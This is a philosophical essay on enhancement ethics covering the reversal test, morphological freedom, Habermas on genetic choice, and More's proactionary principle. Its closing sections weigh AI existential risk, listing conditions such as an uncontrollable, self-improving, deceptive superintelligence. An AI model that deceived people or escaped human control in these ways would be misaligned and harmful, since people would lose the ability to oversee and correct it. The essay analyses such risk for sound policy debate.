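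The third step rests on a mathematical argument. Let V(x) be how good the consequences are when the trait is at level x. If a small rise and a small fall would both make things worse, then V has a peak, or local optimum, at the present level. A typical curve has only a few peaks, and at other points a small step in one direction is an improvement. It would be a surprising coincidence if the present level of human intelligence were exactly at a peak, so a critic who thinks it is needs to explain why.

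In *Beyond Therapy*, Kass's council came close to applying the test to its own view. After raising many doubts about longer lives, it asked whether it would be better to undo some of the last century's gains. The council said that it would not want shorter lives and that it did not take the present lifespan to be ideal, but then dropped the subject. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it needs to say why.

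The reversal test only shifts the burden of proof. It also works best for small changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote, because a large change is more likely to overshoot the optimum. Agar can therefore accept the whole argument, since his case for stopping at moderate enhancement amounts to saying that humanity is below the optimum but not far from it.

### The double reversal test

A critic might reply that the present level isn't ideal but that changing it would be too burdensome or too risky. Bostrom and Ord address this reply with a second version of the test, based on a story about a poisoned water supply.

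A hazardous chemical gets into the water, and nobody can remove it or find another source. It will cause mild brain damage and lower everyone's intelligence. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel the loss, and people take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will gradually recover, and because the therapy is permanent, they will end up cleverer than anyone was before the accident. With made-up numbers, the story runs like this:

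| Stage | Effect of chemical | Effect of therapy | Average intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Chemical present, no therapy | −5 | 0 | 95 |
| Chemical present, with therapy | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| Chemical gone | 0 | +5 | 105 |

Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should now put poison in the water to keep the average at 100. Almost everyone would find that absurd. Anyone who rejects it seems to accept that moving from 100 to 105 is good overall, even counting the costs and risks of the change. A society that had never had the accident could make the same move by taking the therapy, so they argue there is a strong case that it should.

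"Keeping the status quo" can mean keeping intelligence at its present level or refraining from interfering. In ordinary debates about enhancement the two go together, so a critic never has to say which one they care about. In the story they conflict, because when the chemical disappears, people can keep intelligence at its present level only by interfering.

One can resist this argument because people may have other reasons for refusing to poison the water. They may think poisoning people is wrong, whatever the average turns out to be, or they may prefer to leave things alone, which could also be a bias. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two situations might differ morally in ways unrelated to consequences, such as the difference between acting and allowing, but they claim that the expected consequences are about the same. That claim depends on their stipulation that the therapy is safe. By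 the time the chemical disappears, people have lived with the therapy for years and would know about any slow side effects, whereas a society considering it for the first time would not.

### When the present level is a good one

The reasoning about peaks assumes that the present level is arbitrary, which is a mistake when people have arranged their lives around it. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, so changing it in either direction would be expensive and bring little benefit. A critic who opposes changing people's height therefore passes both tests. Bostrom and Ord expect that higher intelligence would also require adjustments, such as new school curricula and new rules for games, but they point out that these would be made only once, while the benefits would last.

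On risk, they argue that uncertainty is no reason to refuse enhancement unless the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and that people imagine losses more easily than gains. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen science, poetry or humour. Cleverer people might also be better at handling dangers such as pandemics. These points are reasonable, but a society that waits can usually still enhance people later, while a bad inheritable change may be hard to undo. Waiting to learn more can therefore be sensible even when the expected gains exceed the expected losses.

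Some goods are valuable because they put people ahead of others. The bioethicist Søren Holm asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. If intelligence were valuable only for getting ahead, raising everyone's equally would achieve nothing. By the same reasoning, lowering everyone's equally would do no harm, but hardly anyone believes that, because less intelligent people would cure fewer diseases. The objection to raising everyone equally does work for height, since being tall may help a person only as long as others are shorter.

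The reversal test works less well against objections about inequality. If only the rich could afford enhancement, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether it would be good for the rich to suffer slight brain damage, since that would make society more equal. Most critics would say no, and would then have to explain why the intelligence of the rich is just right as it is. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that this doesn't work for someone of average welfare, because either raising or lowering that person's welfare would make society less equal. A critic would still have to show that the loss of equality outweighs everything the person gains from enhancement.

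The reversal test has little force against Sandel. He seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he would welcome a reduction, and Bostrom and Ord allow that his view may pass the test. The test also doesn't address Kass's argument about drugs and achievement, because he objects to how a person acquires an ability, while the test considers only changes in its level.

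### Why evolution has not already made the improvement

A trait's present level might also be good because natural selection has been adjusting it for hundreds of thousands of years. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the ratio of heart size to body size, since selection would have weeded out worse ratios. The argument is worth taking seriously because even medicine often goes wrong when doctors try to repair a body they only partly understand, and improving a healthy one seems harder.

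Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn this into a question about any proposed improvement, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if it would be so good, why have humans not already evolved that way? They compare evolution to a great engineer whose work a mediocre technician wants to modify, and look for cases in which the technician could still succeed. They find three kinds of answer to the challenge.

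Human evolution made tradeoffs under conditions that no longer hold. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that used even more energy could have been fatal. Many people now have more food than they need, so a treatment that gave them more mental energy and burned more calories might benefit them, even though it would have harmed their ancestors.

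**Evolutionary restrictions.** Natural selection works in small steps and without foresight, so it can miss an improvement when the steps towards it are harmful. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, gives the appendix as an example. The appendix does little and can become fatally infected, so our ancestors might have done better without one. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so selection could not shrink it gradually without increasing that risk along the way, whereas a surgeon can remove it in a single operation.

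**Value discordance.** Selection favours whatever spreads a person's genes, which is often not what the person wants. Contraceptives let people have sex without having children. Humans unsurprisingly never evolved a way to turn off their fertility, and people who want to plan their families have no reason to regard its absence as nature's wisdom.

The challenge can count against an enhancement, as it does with drugs such as modafinil that keep people awake. If sleep only saved energy, well-fed people could get by with less of it. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so Bostrom and colleagues advise caution. They argue that anyone who proposes an improvement should be able to say what disadvantage it would have had for our ancestors, and why that disadvantage has gone or is worth accepting. If nobody can identify a disadvantage, there may be a hidden one, such as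 a serious side effect.

A good answer removes only one reason for doubt, since the treatment might still fail for another reason. It is also easy to invent a story about why a trait would have been a handicap on the savannah, and such stories are hard to check. The appendix example rests on evidence that people with genes for a small appendix get appendicitis more often. Bostrom and Sandberg also mention a suggestion that the distractibility now diagnosed as ADHD once helped people notice predators, which is plausible but much harder to test. A researcher who relied on such a story to justify a concentration drug would still need to run long trials.

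## Morphological freedom, the right to change one's own body

An adult may have a right to use a drug or an implant even if they are wrong about its benefits. Transhumanists call this right morphological freedom, and it includes the right to refuse. More first used the term for an ability, rather than a right. In his 1993 article "Technological Self-Transformation", people have it if they can change their bodies "at will", whether by uploading, nanotechnology, surgery or changes to their genes. A glossary by More (2001) repeats the definition and dates it to April 1992. People can be unable to do something, such as grow wings, without anyone having violated their rights. Anders Sandberg turned the idea into a claim about how people must treat one another.

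### How Sandberg derives the right

Sandberg (2001), in *Morphological Freedom*, a talk he gave at a transhumanist conference in Berlin, builds the right out of others that he expects his audience to accept already:

1. People have a right to life, meaning that others may not stop them from surviving. They also have a right to seek happiness, since there would be little point in living without at least the chance of a happy life.
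2. To survive, people must be free to act in their own interest. They also differ about what happiness is, and even those who share a goal disagree about how to reach it, so they need freedom to try different approaches. The first two rights therefore imply a right to freedom.
3. Anyone who can threaten a person's body can make that person obey. The rights to life and freedom would be worthless without a right to one's own body.
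4. Some people's pursuit of happiness requires a bodily change, whether that means dyeing their hair or changing their sex. If they are free and their bodies are their own, they have a right to make it.
5. Thought depends on the brain, so freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity. Preventing people from changing their brains would keep them from mental states that they could otherwise reach.

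Some philosophers reject the starting point, that people have natural rights. In a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg acknowledges that Jeremy Bentham called such rights "nonsense on stilts". He replies that if they exist at all, even as cultural inventions that protect people, they would include life and liberty. That seems fair, and few critics of enhancement would deny those two rights.

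The step from a right to one's body to a right to alter it is more doubtful. A tenant may keep intruders out of a flat but may not knock down its walls. Sandberg's argument requires that people own their bodies, as More had argued in an essay on self-ownership, and anyone who shares Sandel's view of life as a gift will resist that claim. A right to seek happiness also doesn't include a right to every means of getting it, since someone who needs money to be happy still has no right to steal it. Sandberg can answer that people who change their own bodies take nothing from anyone else, which is usually true, but his argument depends on it.

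Sandberg's extension of the right to the brain is contestable too. Freedom of thought usually protects the thoughts people have, and he stretches it to cover thoughts they could have after changing their brains. His later chapter adds that learning a skill physically changes the brain, so preventing all such change would prevent learning. He also suggests that deliberately changing oneself is part of being a person. These points show that nobody may stop another person's brain from changing, but not that every method of changing it deserves equal protection, because a government that bans a memory drug still leaves people free to study.

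Sandberg limits his case to informed, consenting adults. He sets aside people with mental illness, "pre-persons" such as embryos, and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. Leaving out motivation is a large concession for a transhumanist. More promised in his letter to Mother Nature that people would reshape their motives, and emotion is one of the three capacities that Bostrom wants to enhance. Consent is hard to interpret when a treatment will change what the patient wants, because the patient may be glad afterwards only as a result of that change.

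### Protection against forced treatment

Morphological freedom is a negative right in both of Sandberg's accounts. Other people may not force a person to change or stop them from changing, but they don't have to help. If he wants green skin, he writes, that is his own problem. He thinks it would be unreasonable to make people support changes they consider harmful or unethical, though compassion may give them a separate reason to help. In the later chapter he uses the categories of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a liberty to modify their body, limited by their duties to others, and a claim on other people not to interfere.

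The argument for the right that Sandberg calls possibly the most compelling doesn't depend on the derivation. He asks us to imagine that doctors can restore function to many disabled people. In a country with national health care, officials who want to cut costs will be tempted to cure them, because supporting a disabled person is expensive. Many disabled people would welcome a cure. Others have worked enormously hard to live with their condition and made it part of who they are, and they often experience the suggestion of a cure as an attack on their dignity. An official who forced a cure on them could sincerely believe that it was good for society.

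Sandberg thinks that a ban on forced procedures would be better than nothing but too weak, because an official could still declare that people who refused treatment were irresponsible and wasting public money. He therefore wants both a right to have a different body and protection from discrimination. He also rejects limiting this right to people whose bodies differ because of illness or accident. Some deaf people want cochlear implants and others don't, and as such treatments spread, it will become harder to say which bodies are natural and which are chosen.

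He supports this by arguing that governments and large organisations have committed the worst abuses of biomedicine, because a central authority that makes a bad decision imposes it on a whole society. Individuals may be wrong just as often, but the consequences are limited to individuals.

The example makes a good case for a right to refuse treatment but a weaker one for a right to change one's body. A country could let every adult refuse treatment and still forbid most enhancements, just as many countries let patients turn down any drug but not buy any drug they like. Sandberg links the two rights partly on political grounds. He expects people to lose their fear of new procedures as they become familiar, and he thinks that protections based only on fear will then lose support, while a right that also lets people use the technology will keep its defenders. He may be right about public opinion,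 but public support for a right doesn't show that people have it.

Recent lawmaking on brain technology has concentrated on limiting what others may do to people or learn about them. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect physical and psychic integrity, and to give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes an Alabama bill, HB 263, that would bar companies and other covered entities from disclosing or transferring a consumer's neural data without express consent. In Spain, the government's open-data portal datos.gob.es (2026) discusses a proposed right to mental privacy, with informed consent as a first barrier. These three measures contain little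 about what people may do to their own brains.

### Children who cannot consent

Morphological freedom is a right over one's own body, so it doesn't entitle parents to alter a child's. Parents who wanted to select or edit embryos would need another justification, such as reproductive freedom or the child's interests. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks only preventing serious disease can justify such interventions. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species* (2003), he argues that someone who heals an embryo can presume the future person's consent, whereas someone who gives it a talent acts on their own preferences.

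Parents also shape children by bringing them up, but Habermas sees a moral difference between upbringing and genetic selection. A daughter can argue with parents who push her towards music, and later break away, but she cannot argue with their choice of musical genes for her. He accepts that she may feel no loss of freedom if she adopts the genetically chosen ambition as her own. He worries about "dissonant cases", in which she wants something else but her parents' plan is built into her body.

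Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, separates two of Habermas's arguments against genetic enhancement. The first is that enhanced children would feel unable to reject their parents' expectations. The second is that people can see themselves as authors of their own lives only if nobody chose their genes. Pugh points out that the second argument fits badly with Habermas's approval of therapy, because removing a disease gene also replaces chance with choice. A mother's diet also affects her child before birth, and hardly anyone thinks this stops the child from becoming an independent person.

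The argument about expectations is harder to answer. Some liberals would enhance only traits that are useful in almost any life, such as memory. Habermas objects that being unable to forget can be a curse. Pugh replies that parents can only act on reasonable expectations, as they do when they read bedtime stories without being sure of the effect. Bostrom adds that the children will probably have better technology than their parents and could undo the change. But Pugh notes that a child might wait years before anyone accepted her consent, and might not dare to complain if her parents had paid a lot. Habermas therefore has a stronger case against choosing a specialised talent than against improving general health or memory.

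New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* replies more bluntly that other people's acts and omissions have determined what everyone is like, so if that destroys autonomy, nobody has ever had any. Blackford calls the fear for family relations "overblown", since parents and children are unequal anyway. Habermas can answer both by repeating that children can talk back to the parents raising them, but this is only partly true, because no child negotiates over her first language. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024), a reassessment of Habermas's book, still finds the argument from autonomy promising.

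### Rivals and prices

Adults can also lose the practical freedom to refuse. If most surgeons took a drug that kept them alert, one who declined might lose work even though nobody forced her to take it. Sandberg doubts that everyone would follow the majority in a society that values diversity. When most people adopt a technology, he says, those who avoid it stand out more, and some people like that. This argument is more convincing for tattoos than for enhancements that improve exam results.

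Sandberg cites a survey in which between 35% and 54% of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory, wakefulness and ability in languages or maths. Only 13% would enhance their empathy, and 9% their kindness. He concludes that people want to stay who they are but be better at it. But the popular traits are also the ones that help students compete, so the figures give some reason to expect an arms race.

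A negative right gives no protection against a rival who uses a drug to study longer, because the rival isn't using force. Sandberg's own example suggests this is a gap, because he objects when an official shames disabled people who refuse treatment. Protection from discrimination could extend to workers who refuse enhancement, but it would restrict employers, so it would go further than a right to be left alone.

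Critics also fear that only the rich could afford enhancement. Sandberg answers that the cost of a technology usually falls exponentially relative to wages. Technologies also spread much faster than human generations pass, which matters for treatments that affect children or lifespan. He thinks regulation can keep prices artificially high, and that the best remedy is to encourage many different people to develop and use the treatments.

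His reply works well for pills and devices that factories can produce in bulk, but less well for treatments that need surgeons, nurses and years of follow-up, because skilled labour does not get cheaper as computer chips do. Even if falling prices eventually brought everyone the treatment, the first people to enhance their intelligence could use their lead to gain lasting wealth and power.

### Disability and the right to be helped

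Sandberg regards disabled people as natural allies of transhumanists, since both want control over their own bodies. Some disability scholars reject the alliance. Hall (2018), in *Second Thoughts on Disability and Enhancement*, argues that transhumanist arguments for radical enhancement depend on denigrating disabled people's bodies and lives. Many in the field prefer the social model of disability, which Hughes (2010) describes in *Defining Disability in an Age of Enhancement*. On this model, barriers come as much from society's refusal to accommodate people as from their physical limitations, so a ramp may be a better remedy than new legs.

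Sandberg replies that a freedom to choose one's body has to include the freedom to choose very different ones. No single body could be best in every respect, so he sees no reason why people should converge on one ideal. This answers the charge that morphological freedom itself ranks bodies, but not Hall's charge about transhumanists' arguments, which often start from human limitations and describe them as defects.

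In *A Transhumanist Fault Line Around Disability* (2010), Heather Bradshaw and Ruud ter Meulen compared the positions of Hughes and Sandberg. Schweitzer (2014), who writes about prosthetic arms and uses one himself, discusses their paper at length and takes two dangers from it. A society that only leaves people alone may abandon those who need help, while one that holds that everyone ought to enhance may oppress those who don't want to. *To Fail to Enhance is to Disable* comes close to the second danger, because it argues for an obligation to enhance that extends to parents who could give their child certain health advantages.

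Nobody knows in advance whether an enhancement will be good for a particular person. Schweitzer writes that even sighted teachers lack a realistic understanding of what partially sighted pupils experience. He concludes that individuals must choose for themselves and must have a real option to refuse the technology or remove it. A socket prosthesis can be taken off at once, but one anchored in the bone leaves a permanent opening in the skin, with a risk of infection, and makes the user dependent on a medical team. Exercising morphological freedom can therefore reduce a person's freedom to change their body later.

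Two other critics want more than non-interference. Gregor Wolbring argues that a negative right lets the most able people set the standard and leaves others behind. Dale Carrico argues that real consent requires trustworthy information and support such as a guaranteed income and universal health care, because poverty can force a person's choice. Sandberg sees this as the old dispute between liberals and social democrats over who should pay, and notes that both critics want a stronger right than his. He is largely correct, but the dispute matters to people who cannot afford the body they want, because a right that obliges nobody to help them may change nothing for them.

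### Rights among unequal people

Steve Fuller, a social epistemologist at the University of Warwick, raises a problem for the theory of rights that Sandberg relies on. In *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, Fuller (2016) traces that theory to John Locke, who assumed that people are roughly equal by nature. On Fuller's reading, Locke meant that people are equally powerful and equally vulnerable overall, though in different respects, so each needs the others. Someone who no longer aged or fell ill, and could think much faster than everyone else, might not need other people.

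Unlike Fukuyama, who fears that posthumans would lack a shared human essence, Fuller describes a practical condition that has made it reasonable for people to accept common rules, and that enhancement could remove. Transhumanists can reply that modern societies give full rights to people who are too ill or disabled to offer much in return, so rights need not rest on mutual need. This is a good moral reply, but nobody in those societies is strong enough to ignore everyone else, and a moral principle may not restrain somebody who is.

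Limiting the technology to therapy would preserve rough equality if people could agree on where therapy ends. Tabachnick's *The Blurred Line Between Therapy and Enhancement* argues that they cannot, because there is no set standard of normal health and no agreement about what counts as a disability.

Fuller also worries about responsibility. Locke's idea of a person lets courts punish individuals for what they did rather than for their rank or family. It requires someone to remain the same person over time, while morphological freedom, in Fuller's view, is more about being who one wants to be now. Uploading would make the problem worse, because a thousand uploaded minds might share one computer and acquire one another's memories until it was unclear how many people there were. He considers counting them for political purposes the way the British music charts count songs, where a hundred streams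 equal one download. The proposal is half playful, but a society that gave each person one vote would need some way to count them.

### The limits Sandberg accepts

In the later chapter, Sandberg finds that how far the right extends depends on what justifies it. If the right rests on autonomy, it cannot cover changes that destroy autonomy. If it rests on people's interests, it excludes nearly every case of someone permanently reducing their own intelligence. A right based on a human capacity for self-creation would protect every change except those that end that capacity.

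Sandberg accepts that some modifications are too dangerous, but he doesn't think outsiders can easily weigh the danger against the benefit. Todd Huffman had a magnet put in one of his fingertips to experience sensing magnetic fields, and expected no practical use from it. The value of that experience depends heavily on the person having it. Sandberg therefore pays more attention to how people handle risk. Huffman carefully worked out how to minimise the danger, whereas someone who takes no precautions may be acting irrationally and may lack the capacity to consent. Sandberg suggests asking whether the person would still want the procedure if a doctor could do it painlessly, which would distinguish people who want the new ability from those who want the pain.

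He also suggests that people who experiment on themselves may owe others a record of what happened, because later users could learn from it. Critics of self-experimentation worry that it might pressure colleagues to take the same risks. These limits are mild, and they suit activities in which a mistake would mainly harm the person who made it.

### From one's own risks to everyone's

If a company builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, the system could kill people who never agreed to the project or even heard of it, which makes the company's position different from Huffman's. Sandberg's derivation starts from everyone's right not to have others prevent their survival, so it counts against the builders from its first step. He trusts individuals with personal decisions because, unlike governments' mistakes, theirs don't spread through society. His reason for distrusting governments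 would also apply to a private laboratory whose mistake could reach everyone.

Drivers and airlines endanger others without their consent every day, and a rule against all such risks would stop most human activity. People tolerate these risks because each is small, because most of those exposed also benefit from transport, and because courts can make a careless driver pay compensation. Courts could not compensate anyone for human extinction. Defenders of AI development can still argue that the danger is small or that everyone would benefit. Those arguments may succeed, but they depend on the size of the risks and benefits and on who should weigh them, not on the developers' rights over their own bodies.

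A transhumanist might object that restricting AI would take away the means of self-transformation, for example if only a superintelligence could work out how to stop ageing. Sandberg notes that morphological freedom expands as new technologies appear, so a restriction could keep it narrower than it would otherwise be. But the liberty he describes is limited by duties to others. Even if a patient has a right to take an experimental vaccine, that right does not allow anyone to grow a lethal virus in a flat to develop one.

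The same limit appears in the Transhumanist Bill of Rights, which Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's candidate for US president in 2016, took to the Capitol in December 2015. Its third article, as quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, lets people do what they like with their bodies or intelligence "so long as it doesn't hurt anyone". The article gives sentient artificial intelligences the same freedom. Without the condition about harm, it would protect a machine that redesigned itself into a superintelligence, even if that endangered humans.

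Merging with AI is harder to classify, because it begins with a person's own body. An implant that let someone consult an AI system of ordinary ability would mainly endanger the user, so morphological freedom would protect the choice to have one, provided the user understood the risks and handled them responsibly. If the implant also altered the user's motives, it would belong with the cases Sandberg set aside.

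More's definition of morphological freedom includes uploading, and an uploaded person who kept improving might become superintelligent and gain as much power over others as any machine a company could build. The people in danger would have little reason to care whether the superintelligence had once been human. Morphological freedom can therefore protect the early steps of such a change, but not a step that would let one person overpower everyone else. A right to merge with an AI system also does not include a right to build a dangerous one for that purpose.

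## The proactionary principle and its use on AI

Morphological freedom covers what people do to their own bodies. For technologies that also affect everyone else, More proposed the proactionary principle, under which people may innovate unless someone can justify stopping them. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, found in many environmental treaties, under which officials should act against a possible harm before scientists have confirmed it.

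### What the principle presumes

More's draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, released for public comment, traces the rule to the Vital Progress Summit, a discussion the Extropy Institute held in 2004. Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey were among the keynote participants. The draft had seven points. More's longer *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) announces nine component principles but lists ten.

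He argues that because the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, the burden of proof falls on anyone who proposes a restriction. They must show that the harm is both severe and significantly probable, and the restriction must be proportionate to it. If the technology also brings benefits, decision-makers should discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it.

More also wants decision-makers to compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and to estimate what people would lose by giving up the technology. He says they should treat natural risks on the same basis as technological ones, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should also set a date for revisiting the decision, far enough ahead for conditions to have changed.

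This is a lot to ask of forecasters. Max More calls for disinterested experts, devil's advocates and review panels, although he argues in the *Principles of Extropy* that societies are too complex for any group of experts to direct. He can answer that forecasting one technology's effects is easier than running an economy. But when the forecasts are poor, the outcome depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof.

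### Weak and strong precaution

Max More writes as an opponent of the precautionary principle, but he distinguishes several versions of it. Under the weak version, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The strong version, which he takes from the Wingspread Declaration, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

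| | Strong precaution (Wingspread) | Weak precaution (Rio) | Proactionary principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that calls for action | Any threat to health or the environment | Serious or irreversible damage | Harm that is both severe and significantly probable |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Whoever wants to go ahead | The wording doesn't assign it | Whoever wants a restriction |
| Costs of restricting | The wording doesn't mention them | Measures must be cost-effective | Count as fully as the technology's direct effects |

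More also quotes a stricter rule, which would forbid every new technology until someone proves scientifically that it is harmless. He gives no source for the rule, and nobody could satisfy it, since even aspirin injures some patients.

More thinks that all versions of the precautionary principle are biased against progress, because people who apply them imagine the worst a technology could do but assume that refusing it will do no harm. He also argues that restrictions can damage health, because they hold back economic growth and people in poorer countries tend to be less healthy. These objections are good ones against the strong version but weaker against the Rio wording, which an official who counted lost benefits as a harm could apply much as More would wish.

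The two sides would still disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) point out in *Knowing and acting* that people's views on this tend to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. A company that profits from production benefits if it can act now and fix problems later, while people whose water it might contaminate benefit if it waits.

### A new drug under each rule

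Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disease kills 10,000 people a year and trials suggest that a new drug would save half of them. Some animals on high doses have suffered liver damage, and nobody knows whether the drug would also harm people's livers. At worst, it would kill 500 patients a year. Another trial, lasting two years, would settle the question.

Under strong precaution, the manufacturer must show that the drug is safe. If officials keep it off the market until the trial ends, 10,000 people it would have saved will die. Under weak precaution, officials may act before they are certain, because liver damage is serious, but they must choose a measure whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They might allow the drug and require regular blood tests.

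Under the proactionary principle, an official who wanted to delay the drug would have to show that waiting was better. The official could not do so, because even in the worst case the drug saves ten times as many people as it kills. Patients would get it at once, with compensation for anyone it injured and a review when the trial ended. But if the drug treated baldness instead, and the animal evidence made the danger probable enough, More's principle would also support waiting.

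The example favors More's argument by treating the drug's benefit as known. People know the drug would save 5,000 lives a year only because somebody ran trials, and a manufacturer that doesn't have to prove anything has less reason to pay for them. More could reply that doctors, insurers and the fear of lawsuits would still push it to test the drug.

He is right that delay also harms people. The essay *techno humanism is techno optimism for the 21st century* criticizes the 23 years that the RTS,S malaria vaccine spent in clinical trials. It attributes six of those years to precautions by the World Health Organization after other regulators had approved the vaccine.

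### More's 2023 essay on AI

More applied his approach to AI in a 2023 essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". He argued that people who fear superintelligence should give more weight to how much good it could do, and he opposed regulation that blocks an innovation until someone proves it safe. He also discussed a list of conditions for an AI catastrophe, which he took from the writer Rohit Krishnan. The British futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, reproduces the list. For AI to cause the catastrophe, it would have to:

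- have real intelligence;
- be agentic, meaning that it pursues goals on its own;
- be able to act in the world;
- be uncontrollable;
- be unique;
- have an alien morality;
- improve itself;
- be deceptive.

More would hold the creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, including product recalls, and through property law, contract law and insurance. This follows from his earlier complaint that precautionary rules bypass the common law, which judges build up case by case. Under the common law, people pay for injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. In an earlier article, More also suggested industry standards, self-regulation and public scorecards as alternatives to restricting a technology.

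Max More opposes a central Department of AI. In a comment on Wood's post, he wrote that such agencies nearly always regulate in the harmful way, and named the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the classic example. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Capture could make a regulator too lax, or too strict if large companies welcome expensive rules that keep smaller rivals out. In the earlier article, More worried that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everybody.

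### Multiplying the conditions

If a catastrophe requires all eight conditions, its probability is the chance that they all hold. Suppose someone gives each condition a 50% chance and treats them as independent, so that learning that one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.5 to the eighth power, or about 0.4%. That sounds reassuring, even though the same person thought each condition was as likely as not.

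The conditions probably aren't independent. A machine that could improve itself would probably also become better at deceiving people and harder to control. Suppose all eight depend on one background fact, such as whether present methods can produce superintelligence, and that fact has a 50% chance of being true. Each condition has a 90% chance of holding if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold rises to about 21.5%.

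Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. Several similar systems might do as much damage as a unique one. A machine that could openly overpower people would not need to deceive them, and one built with enough power would not need to improve itself. There may also be several routes to disaster, each with its own conditions.

| Invented assumptions | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
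| Eight independent conditions, each 50% | 0.5⁸ | 0.4% |
| Eight conditions, each 50% overall, that depend on one background fact | (0.5 × 0.9⁸) + (0.5 × 0.1⁸) | 21.5% |
| Only five of the conditions necessary, independent, each 50% | 0.5⁵ | 3.1% |
| Four independent routes, each with five such conditions | 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)⁴ | 11.9% |

None of these figures is an estimate of the real danger. A pessimist could equally list eight things that must go right for humanity to survive, give each a 50% chance, and conclude that the chance of survival is 0.4%. Multiplication gives the right answer only if people estimate each probability assuming that the earlier conditions hold, and include only conditions that are necessary for a disaster.

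### Wood's criticisms and More's reply

Wood shares More's hopes for superintelligence, but he thinks More presents a false choice between stopping AI out of fear and rushing towards its benefits. He compares the situation to a journey towards a lush valley beyond a dangerous river. Besides turning back or plunging in, the travellers can look for an easier crossing or build a bridge, which Wood calls responsible development.

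In his comment, More denied that he wanted the benefits as fast as possible without safety measures. His essay had ended with measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing, and he pointed out that someone who thought as Wood described would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability. This answers the charge fairly well. Both men want some caution and disagree mainly about how to achieve it.

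Wood's second criticism is that people should add the probabilities rather than multiply them, because there are many ways to reach a catastrophe. Someone might misconfigure or hack an advanced AI, or it might have a design flaw, meet conditions that its creators did not expect, or interact badly with other AI systems. Adding is roughly right when the routes are separate and each is unlikely. But Wood expects a catastrophe to come from a combination of two or more adverse developments, so a sound estimate would multiply the probabilities of the conditions within each route and then combine the results across routes.

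More wrote that this criticism gave him the most to think about. He admitted that he "was uneasy about the multiplicative approach", and said that after explaining it he had presented his own list of obstacles to AI disaster without multiplying them. He still thinks the approach mostly suits the scenario he calls AI doom, but he accepts that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks. He concludes that he and Wood may not disagree much. His concession matters more than this conclusion suggests, because some of Wood's other routes could also end in extinction, in which case a low probability for one scenario is weak evidence that superintelligence is safe to build.

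Finally, Wood responds to More's claim that regulation which forbids trial and error reduces learning. He agrees that people should be allowed to make mistakes with local effects and learn from them, but wants a different approach where a mistake could have global and ruinous effects. More replies that regulation could work this way in theory, but that real agencies follow their incentives. He recommends the work of Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how officials and interest groups pursue their own advantage.

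More's warning about agencies is fair, but courts have weaknesses too. The Institute for Law & AI considers liability a critical tool but expects AI to create difficulties for it that may result in the wrong people being penalised and victims going uncompensated. Courts may also be slow to respond, because judges can rule only on the cases in front of them.

### When nobody survives the error

Trial and error works because someone survives each error and can learn from it. After an air crash, investigators find the fault and engineers correct it in other aircraft. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the fault. Developers might learn enough from smaller failures to prevent the fatal one, especially if AI progress comes in surges, as More expects, rather than in a single leap. But those lessons would help only if the smaller failures came first and had the same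 causes as the fatal one.

A good safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each release of a powerful new system carried a 1% risk of extinction (another invented number), the chance of fifty safe releases in a row would still be about 60%. People who had lived through all fifty might easily and wrongly conclude that there was no danger.

In *The Proactionary Principle*, More gives priority to risks to human life, and to irreversible effects over temporary ones. Nobody could adapt to extinction, so the discount for adaptation would not apply. But he also puts proven threats before hypothetical ones, immediate threats before distant ones, and more certain threats before less certain ones. Extinction caused by AI would be lethal and irreversible, but it remains hypothetical, and he doesn't explain which consideration should take priority. He recommends the measure with the highest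 expected value, however, so even a small chance of extinction could justify a strict restriction.

Somebody would still have to establish that the chance was significant. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, want companies to bear the burden of showing that their AI products are safe. Who bears the burden matters more for superintelligence than for the liver drug, because a two-year trial can settle a dispute about a drug. Nobody can test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone without risking that outcome, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will probably lose.

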